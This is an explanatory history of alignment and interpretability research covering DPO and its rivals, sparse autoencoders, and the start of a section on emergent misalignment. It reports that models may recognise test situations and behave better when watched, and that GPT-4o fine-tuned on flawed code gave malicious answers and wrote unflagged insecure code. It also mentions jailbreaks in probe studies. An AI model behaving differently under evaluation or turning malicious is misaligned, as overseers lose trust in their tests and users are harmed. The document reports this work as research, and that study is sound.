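The group also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent that can be written as a ratio of two language models' probabilities. The equivalent predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best model, so the substitution loses nothing. This explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

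However, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so a model can lower it while becoming less likely to give the answer people preferred. If the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47. Meta's engineers later had to correct for this problem.

### What the Stanford experiments showed

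In the cleanest but least realistic test, a version of GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a program that detects positive sentiment supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward. Across 22 training runs, some of which used other methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift from the starting model, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the group used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the human comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling setting. PPO's results fell sharply when sampling was more random, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human summaries and PPO won 26%.

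A direct comparison between DPO and PPO summaries was closer. Human volunteers preferred DPO's 58% of the time, on 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked for the better and more concise summary, but 47% when it asked only for the better one, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. The researchers reasonably used the prompt about conciseness for their main results because it matched people's judgements more closely. The comparison is good evidence that DPO performs about as well as PPO with far less work, but a 54% preference from a judge this sensitive to wording is weak evidence that it performs better.

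The group had no usable PPO model for the dialogue test, so they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Based on the summary results, they treated this method as a rough substitute for PPO. They used DPO to fine-tune a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations released by Anthropic, and it did about as well as the 128-answer method or better.

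Stanford researchers worked out the mathematics of direct preference optimization (DPO), but most of the data and the model used to judge outputs came from companies. The researchers said they had not tested DPO on models "orders of magnitude larger" and did not know whether it suffers from reward over-optimization.

### Google's version, the same month

Zhao and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research posted SLiC-HF less than two weeks before the DPO paper. They had the same complaint about PPO, used the same Reddit comparisons from OpenAI and also trained directly on preferred and rejected answers. Their loss was

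loss = max(0, δ − ln p(preferred) + ln p(rejected)) − λ × ln p(target)

The first part pushes the preferred answer's log-probability above the rejected one's until the gap reaches δ, then stops. The second part, weighted by λ, rewards the model for keeping a good target summary likely, which keeps the model near its starting point without holding a frozen copy in memory.

In the simplest variant, the researchers trained directly on OpenAI's comparisons, and the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspected this happened because other models had written the answers used for training. In their preferred variant, the model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model sorted them into pairs. Human judges chose these summaries over those from OpenAI's PPO-trained model 66% of the time, although Google's model had 770 million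 parameters and OpenAI's had 6 billion. Google's summaries averaged 37 words and OpenAI's 33, and after accounting for length, the two systems were about equal.

Google and Stanford seem to have developed their methods independently. The interval was too short for either group to copy the other and run its experiments, Google's paper does not cite DPO, and the two formulas share no arbitrary detail. Google developed its formula from its own earlier work on calibrating a model's probabilities, while Stanford derived its formula from the RLHF objective. Both groups drew on OpenAI's data and published method, which is enough to explain why they worked on the same problem at the same time.

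Other developers adopted Stanford's version of learning from preference pairs without reinforcement learning, but a university doesn't deserve sole credit for the idea.

### From a small chatbot to Llama 3

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step covered here in applying DPO to larger models. In October 2023, the team at Hugging Face took Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The process used no human ratings. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 processors.

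Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained with a great deal of human feedback. GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers and had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, which may have helped Zephyr's score. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

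Tunstall and colleagues had trained Zephyr only for helpfulness and said they had not considered safety. When Ai2 tested it a month later with prompts designed to elicit toxic text, 64% of its outputs were toxic, compared with none of Llama 2 Chat's. DPO makes a model's answers more like the preferred answers in the data, and whether that counts as alignment depends on who chose those answers and why.

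Ai2's own contribution was to apply DPO to a larger model. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it on Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2, and claimed the first stable use of the method at 70 billion parameters. They used Zephyr's settings and were surprised that these worked unchanged on a model ten times larger. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Its average over seven tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 72.1.

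The link from Zephyr to Tülu 2 is among the best documented in this field. Ivison and colleagues said they followed Zephyr's recipe for Tülu 2, and they used the same unusually low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training step). Nathan Lambert co-wrote both papers. But Tülu 2 is partly university work, since several of its authors were at the University of Washington.

Mistral AI released Mixtral Instruct in December 2023. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's post-training in one sentence, as fine-tuning on instructions followed by DPO on pairs of answers. It cites the Stanford paper but doesn't say where the pairs came from. On a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, Mixtral Instruct was rated 1121 that December, ahead of the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1117 and Tülu 2 with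 DPO at 1110. Seven months after DPO was introduced, two open models trained with it were level with a model OpenAI had been selling.

Meta gave a much fuller account in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its engineers also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. They changed the loss in two ways. First, they excluded the special markers that open and close a message. These appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, and training the model to make them both more and less likely had led it to repeat itself or stop abruptly. Second, they added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely, which closes the loophole in the formula. Meta credited this idea to two earlier papers from 2024.

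Meta still trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for ordinary fine-tuning. It repeated the whole process in six rounds, collecting new human preferences each time and running DPO mainly on the latest batches, which came from the best recent models. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford paper.

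OpenAI added DPO to its paid fine-tuning service in December 2024 so that customers could train GPT-4o on their own preference pairs. OpenAI therefore thought the method good enough to sell, but that does not mean it used DPO to train the original GPT-4o.

Open-source groups made it easier for labs to believe that DPO worked. Mistral could see it working on its own 7-billion-parameter model two months before Mixtral Instruct came out, and Meta could see it working on Llama 2. But both companies cited the Stanford paper for the method, and a capable lab could have learned it from a few pages of that paper. Meta also apparently found its own settings, since its learning rate was 20 times the one that Hugging Face and Ai2 used. At most, the record supports the claim that open-source groups showed DPO was worth trying on a large model.

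### Objections from the labs and from academics

Google DeepMind published the main theoretical objection to DPO in October 2023. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that the drift penalty stops restraining the model when one answer in a pair always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can predict a 100% chance of winning only if the gap in reward is infinite, so DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart, whatever the value of β. This is common because most datasets contain a single judgement for each pair, which means the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison.

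Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a target for the gap. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which adapts DPO to write replies to online reviews, describes IPO as replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. If h is the difference between the two changes in log-probability and τ is the strength of the penalty, the IPO loss is (h − 1/(2τ))². With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in the earlier example, where the preferred answer had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 3. IPO would therefore leave that pair alone, while DPO would keep widening the gap.

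The objection is mathematically correct, but it mattered less in practice than one would expect. Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr fit its training pairs perfectly after one pass through the data, yet its scores on the conversation tests did not suffer. Most developers who use DPO limit the damage by stopping early or by adding a term like Meta's. IPO became one of many variants, and by March 2025 there were enough to justify *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

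The dispute over offline training has had more serious consequences. DPO in its original form learns offline, from a fixed set of answers often written by other models, while PPO learns online, from rewards for new answers that the model writes during training. A model trained offline can drift uncorrected towards kinds of answers that nobody compared. Google's summaries, which kept getting longer, may have been an early example.

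In April 2024 Shusheng Xu, Wei Fu and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, reported in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their tests, including difficult programming contests. This weakens the Stanford comparison, in which PPO may not have been at its best. The next month Yunhao Tang, Daniel Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online training did better than offline training at equal amounts of drift. Changing the loss or enlarging the model did not close the gap. Models trained offline were better at telling good answers from bad but worse at writing good ones.

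That last result partly supports DPO, since it traces the problem to stale data and not to the formula. Another Google DeepMind group had already run DPO online, using a second model to judge new pairs of answers during training, and human raters preferred the results to those of both offline DPO and standard RLHF. Meta's six rounds were a compromise between offline and online DPO. But online DPO has to generate answers during training, which removes much of the computational saving that made DPO attractive to universities.

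In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (June 2024), Hamish Ivison and colleagues at Ai2 found that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved some results by up to 8%. It made sense for a group with a limited budget to spend it on data, and Ai2 kept using DPO.

In the same month, Rafailov and colleagues returned to the question of whether DPO suffers from over-optimization, which they had left open in 2023. They found that it does, much as training with a separate reward model does.

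### Which models still use DPO

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 trained the next models in its series, the largest with 405 billion parameters, in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a computer can check. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still divides post-training into these three kinds of work, and says that preference training largely shapes style while checkable rewards build skills such as mathematics. On this account, the new method supplemented DPO rather than replacing it.

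Ai2 has kept to that order. Its OLMo 3 models of 2025 also have a DPO stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, copied most of that stage's settings. Each DPO run in the study took five hours on six processors, so the method remains useful to researchers who need to train many models for one experiment. A Japanese project released two models trained with DPO as recently as October 2026. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate set of preference pairs for each model, and the developers published both sets.

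Large companies have moved away from DPO to different degrees. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a light DPO stage at the end of training, after online reinforcement learning, and warned that too much fine-tuning or DPO before the reinforcement learning could stop the model from exploring and hurt its reasoning. Alibaba used DPO for Qwen2.5 in 2024 but did not include it in the four training stages it reported for its largest Qwen3 models in May 2025. DeepSeek used DPO for its first general model in January 2024, but by May 2024 it had switched to its own online method, group relative policy optimization, which scores several answers to the same question against one another and needs no value network.

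Checkable rewards probably hastened this. DPO's great advantage was that it let developers avoid building a reinforcement learning system. A company that wants a strong reasoning model has to build one anyway, and can then use it for preference training with little extra work. This is an inference from the order of events, and none of the companies has given it as the reason.

There is almost no public record of how the most capable models use DPO, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use it, dropped it or never adopted it.

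### Who led each stage

Stanford was the first to state and demonstrate DPO, although Google arrived at a similar method by a different route in the same month. Hugging Face and Ai2 led the early work on scaling DPO to models with 7 billion and then 70 billion parameters, and Meta later used it on a model with 405 billion. Mistral and Meta led its adoption in released models.

Several groups outside Stanford tested DPO. Google DeepMind found the flaw in the theory and examined the gap between offline and online training, and researchers at Tsinghua and Ai2 tested DPO against a well-tuned PPO. Academics working on RLHF had mostly tested a method that companies had scaled up, whereas a company lab did much of the work of finding faults in DPO, which came from a university.

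## Who developed sparse autoencoders for interpretability, and who tested them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding out what a model is computing, unlike learning from human feedback and DPO, which change how a model behaves. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by breaking its internal computation into parts.

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from neuroscience. In 2022 researchers at the start-up Conjecture proposed using SAEs to read language models, and in 2023 a group of independent researchers and a team at Anthropic published encouraging results within three weeks of each other. The largest labs then built SAEs with millions of features. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford, MIT and Google DeepMind found that much simpler methods beat SAEs on several practical tasks, and DeepMind's team gave SAE research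 a lower priority.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Trying to understand a neural network by asking what makes each neuron active usually fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a researcher can infer little about the input from knowing that one is active.

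The leading explanation is superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in Korean, that the model represents as a direction in its activation space.

In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, so a network with two neurons can keep only two features fully separate. It can fit in a third by spacing the directions 120 degrees apart, but the features then overlap somewhat. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Text mostly meets this condition, since very few passages are at once in Korean, about contract law and full of computer code.

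### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations, while the other model stays fixed. Its encoder turns each activation into a code, a long list of numbers with one entry for each feature and zeros in most places. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by its number in the code, and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used,

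code = ReLU(M × activation + b)

reconstruction = Mᵀ × code

The rows of M are the feature directions, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to reduce

loss = (distance between activation and reconstruction)² + α × (sum of the numbers in the code)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with α setting its strength.

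Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each of length 1, and an activation equals twice the first direction. With b at zero, the encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns this into the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. Both codes therefore have zero reconstruction error. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so the sparse code has the lower total loss.

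The penalty also causes an SAE of this kind to understate every feature a little. The code (1.95, 0, 0) has a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, which is slightly lower than the 0.2 for the correct answer. Several later designs were attempts to prevent this.

The SAE produces features without names. To label thousands of them, Cunningham and colleagues used a method from OpenAI. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

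### From the visual cortex to language models

The two-part loss is much older than language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, then in Cornell's psychology department, tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they trained an algorithm to rebuild small patches of nature photographs from a set of learned patterns, and penalized it for using many patterns at once. The patterns it learned looked much like the ones to which the cells respond. They tried three formulas for the penalty, and the first SAEs applied to language models used one of them, the absolute value of each number in the code.

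Olshausen also helped apply the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) came from researchers at Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University. The team studied BERT, an early Google language model, and computed each code with an iterative search instead of a trained encoder. One feature was active when "left" meant "departed". A classifier using only that feature identified the verb about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned for the job (96.5 versus 96.3 out of 100). University researchers had earlier done similar work on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words.

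Interest grew after Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its researchers trained tiny networks on artificial data and showed that superposition can arise when features are rarely active. They also suggested ways to deal with it, including building models without superposition and using dictionary learning, the general name for methods like Olshausen and Field's.

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture responded with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They created artificial activations from twice as many known features as dimensions and trained an SAE on them. They were slightly surprised that it recovered the original features almost completely, even when it had room for up to eight times as many features as the data contained. The results looked different on a small language model,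 and the researchers could not tell whether the SAE had found the model's real features. They published anyway so that others could start work.

In mid-2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiment and released code for it, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. According to the post, Trenton Bricken had replicated the result at Anthropic.

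Meanwhile, Anthropic had tried building models without superposition and given up. Bricken and colleagues explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally likely features, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model gets that word right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it turns on for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. If training does not produce readable neurons, researchers have to extract the features afterwards.

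### Two papers in three weeks

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, published results from SAEs trained on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found features that scored as more interpretable than single neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The team worked at or with EleutherAI (a nonprofit that grew out of an online research group), MATS (a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, where Sharkey had moved.

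The features varied in quality. The first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the advantage over other methods nearly disappeared in the model's last layer. The causal tests were more persuasive. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as one would expect.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in early October. Bricken and colleagues studied a simpler model in much more depth. The model had one layer, and the part they analysed had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and published displays so that readers could check.

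Anthropic's paper fairly describes the outside work as independent, but neither side worked in isolation. Conjecture's report starts from Anthropic's results and thanks Bricken for comments. Bricken then repeated the report's main experiment at Anthropic, and Anthropic's paper describes its own method as similar to Sharkey's. Here a start-up influenced a frontier lab, though the lab could have found the method anyway, since it had already named dictionary learning as an option and the formulas were in the neuroscience literature.

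### Millions of features

Only organisations with a lot of computing power could apply SAEs to the largest models. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, describes how Adly Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, but about 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model generated text saying it was the bridge.

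The next month Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. The usual sparsity penalty shrinks the encoder's values, so they dropped it and had the encoder keep only a fixed number of its largest values. To measure how much the SAE missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

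In the spring of 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do basic research on SAEs. That summer it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai soon produced a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one university could do work on this scale. But other academics, including those who found fault with SAEs, mostly used Gemma Scope.

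### What happened when researchers added baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against them. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Most research in 2024 tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, which is easy to measure but might have little to do with usefulness.

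In May 2024 Stephen Casper, the MIT researcher who had led the 2023 critique of RLHF, argued in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic had yet to show that SAEs were more useful in practice than existing methods. He wanted comparisons with baselines, the simpler methods an engineer would otherwise use. He did not think the research was misguided, and he listed several things SAEs might be good for.

Wu, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, made such comparisons in *AxBench* (January 2025). They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and set two tasks. One was to detect whether a passage contained a given concept. The score was the chance that a passage with the concept would rank above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

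SAEs scored 0.695. The average activation for passages with the concept, minus the average for passages without it, gave a direction that scored 0.942. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

The other task was to steer the model towards the concept while it answered an unrelated request. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. To score well, an answer had to express the concept, address the request and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while adding the SAE feature's direction to the activations scored 0.165.

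The detection result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks, because much of the failure came from the feature labels. The competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE relied on a feature whose label a language model had written automatically. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the SAE's detection score rose to 0.917. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly to 0.157.

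In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding SAE-based probes improves results for an engineer who already has several ways to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. On each of 113 datasets, the researchers used validation data to choose the best probe and then measured it on new examples. With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered overall performance. They also did not help on average when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when many labels were wrong.

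Sparse autoencoders did worse than an ordinary probe when the test data differed from the training data, although one might have expected readable features to do well there. One feature appeared to detect mentions of a living room and scored 0.99 in English. It scored 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea.

The MIT researchers also retested a positive result from Anthropic, whose team had reported in October 2024 that SAE features made slightly better classifiers than raw activations on one dataset, when it took each feature's highest value across the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that used only the last word piece, but 8.7% against one that could also use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote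 that it had "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared in this way.

Researchers have also tested whether SAE features reflect anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary models with SAEs trained on models with random weights, and found broadly similar scores on the usual quality measures. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model does with it. This does not explain away causal results such as the apostrophe feature, but it makes a high interpretability score much weaker evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

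### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research". Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was a co-author. The researchers had tried using probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the probes' training data.

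An ordinary linear probe coped better with new jailbreaks than SAE probes did, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The team had expected the SAE probes to do better, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse than the linear probe, and probes that used several were nearly perfect on familiar requests but carried over less well to new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

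SAEs did help the team clean the data. Using them, the team found that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. It removed these clues before running the comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better. But Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods can find such clues too.

The outside tests ran alongside DeepMind's experiments and also influenced the decision. Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They cited three other negative findings: Kantamneni's on probes, Wu's on steering, and a 2024 paper by Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy on removing dangerous knowledge from models. In the discussion below the post, Nanda added that SAEs had known technical faults and that their few successes seemed niche or contrived.

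Some of this outside work had close ties to DeepMind. Nanda was the senior author of the MIT paper, which came out of his group in the MATS programme, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both it and the DeepMind post. Conmy was also on the DeepMind team. Only AxBench had no DeepMind authors, and Wu and colleagues still thanked Nanda for advice on selecting features. Nanda, one of the method's main backers, organised much of the criticism himself, partly with students, and then acted on it, so this was not a case of universities refuting a lab's method and the lab giving way.

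### The defence

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments tested the wrong claim. Even if an SAE broke a model's activations into human concepts perfectly, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than one without that restriction. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on a few human concepts, so a negative answer counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

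Marks thought SAEs would matter most where nobody can collect data that isolate what they want to control. His example came from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper he had co-written while at Northeastern University. A classifier meant to identify people's professions from short biographies had learned to use gender. The researchers read the features' labels and removed those related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too, which weakened the demonstration but not the argument for using SAEs in harder cases.

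Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where a linear probe succeeds. The size of the gap bothered him more than the fact that the SAEs did worse, because it suggested that they had missed the relevant concept.

The two disagreed less than this suggests. Both accepted that SAEs could help generate hypotheses about a model. Marks also granted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be much less hopeful. He had never needed such a list, since he saw SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. This is a reasonable defence of continued work on SAEs, but it gives up the hope that had justified much of the investment.

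*Steering LLMs?* (2026), which borrows its title from the AxBench paper, replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, using AxBench's own ratings on Gemma 2 9B and topics from Stack Exchange forums. AxBench had drawn its concepts from automatic labels, so a different way of choosing concepts and features could change the ranking.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes a model's activations at one point but not how the model computes them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with a modified SAE. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and a transcoder learns to imitate it. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output by way of a sparse code. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable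 Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss as

loss = (distance between the MLP's output and the prediction)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the code)

The only change from the SAE loss is the target. It matters because the transcoder stands in for a step of the computation, so researchers can follow the effect of one feature on another through it. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

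contribution = activity of the earlier feature × overlap between its output direction and the later feature's input direction

The overlap depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. If it is 0.3 and the earlier feature has an activity of 2, the contribution is 0.6. With ordinary SAE features, the influence passes through all of the MLP's neurons, so there is no fixed number like this.

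Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. They used the transcoders to work out part of how GPT-2 handles phrases in which a later year must follow an earlier one.

Anthropic scaled up the approach in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, the same week as DeepMind's negative results. Its researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They said the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the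 prompts they tried.

University researchers improved a tool that Anthropic had made prominent, and Anthropic took up the improvement, citing the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. Anthropic drew only partly on their work, because its own team had described a similar idea in an informal update in January 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the first full demonstration, and their senior author was a DeepMind researcher.

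The tools soon spread beyond the labs again. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released open-source software for circuit tracing. By September, researchers had used transcoders to study models trained on single-cell data, whose features might correspond to biological processes.

### How labs and universities use SAEs in 2026

Anthropic has done the most to document the use of SAEs in testing released models. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers used SAE features to see which internal representations had grown during post-training, and found several related to recognising fake or suspicious situations. This mattered because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise. The documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also reports SAE features, including some related to panic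 and frustration that were active when the model had difficulty settling on an answer. OpenAI has used SAEs to investigate emergent misalignment.

Nanda drew a different lesson from the work on Sonnet 4.5. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he pointed out that simple steering had been more effective in that work than complex methods. His team now chooses problems by their relevance to safety and uses whatever technique works. Google DeepMind still does some work on SAEs, and that same month it released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models.

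Universities have kept working on SAEs, often for purposes that have little to do with safety. The bibliography of *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, includes papers on strengthening refusals, removing knowledge, filtering training data and improving document search. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs to explore the concepts in a model, which fits the view that SAEs are best for discovery.

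Basic doubts about SAEs remain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to the kind of test that began this research, using artificial activations built from known features. Their SAEs recovered only 9% of the features, while Conjecture's had recovered nearly all of them in 2022. The result evidently depends heavily on how researchers construct the data, and nobody knows which construction is closer to a real language model.

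### Who led each stage

Several groups contributed to the idea of using SAEs for interpretability. Olshausen and Field developed the mathematics at a university, Anthropic connected the difficulty of interpreting neurons to superposition, and Conjecture proposed SAEs as a solution and tested them on artificial data. Independent researchers and Anthropic share the credit for demonstrating SAEs on language models, though the independent researchers did so slightly earlier.

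Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led the work of scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Anthropic has led in using them to test models before release. Stanford and MIT did much of the outside testing, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had made freely available. DeepMind researchers helped design the MIT tests and also ran tests of their own, so the most consequential criticism of SAEs came from a lab and universities working together.

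## How did labs take up the finding of emergent misalignment?

Labs can only repeat, explain and guard against emergent misalignment, because it is a finding about how models behave rather than a method they can adopt, such as learning from human feedback, DPO or sparse autoencoders. In February 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI repeated the experiment and proposed an explanation within four months. In November, Anthropic reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning on tasks it uses to train its own products. One of the original control experiments led to a preventive technique called inoculation prompting, which Anthropic reportedly uses in training Claude.

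### A model trained on flawed code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident while testing whether models can describe habits they pick up in fine-tuning, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). A model trained to prefer risky gambles described itself as "bold". The researchers then trained a model to write insecure code and asked it to rate itself. It rated its code's security at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The alignment score led them to look for bad behaviour outside programming.

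The researchers used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. One answer copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the later journal version.

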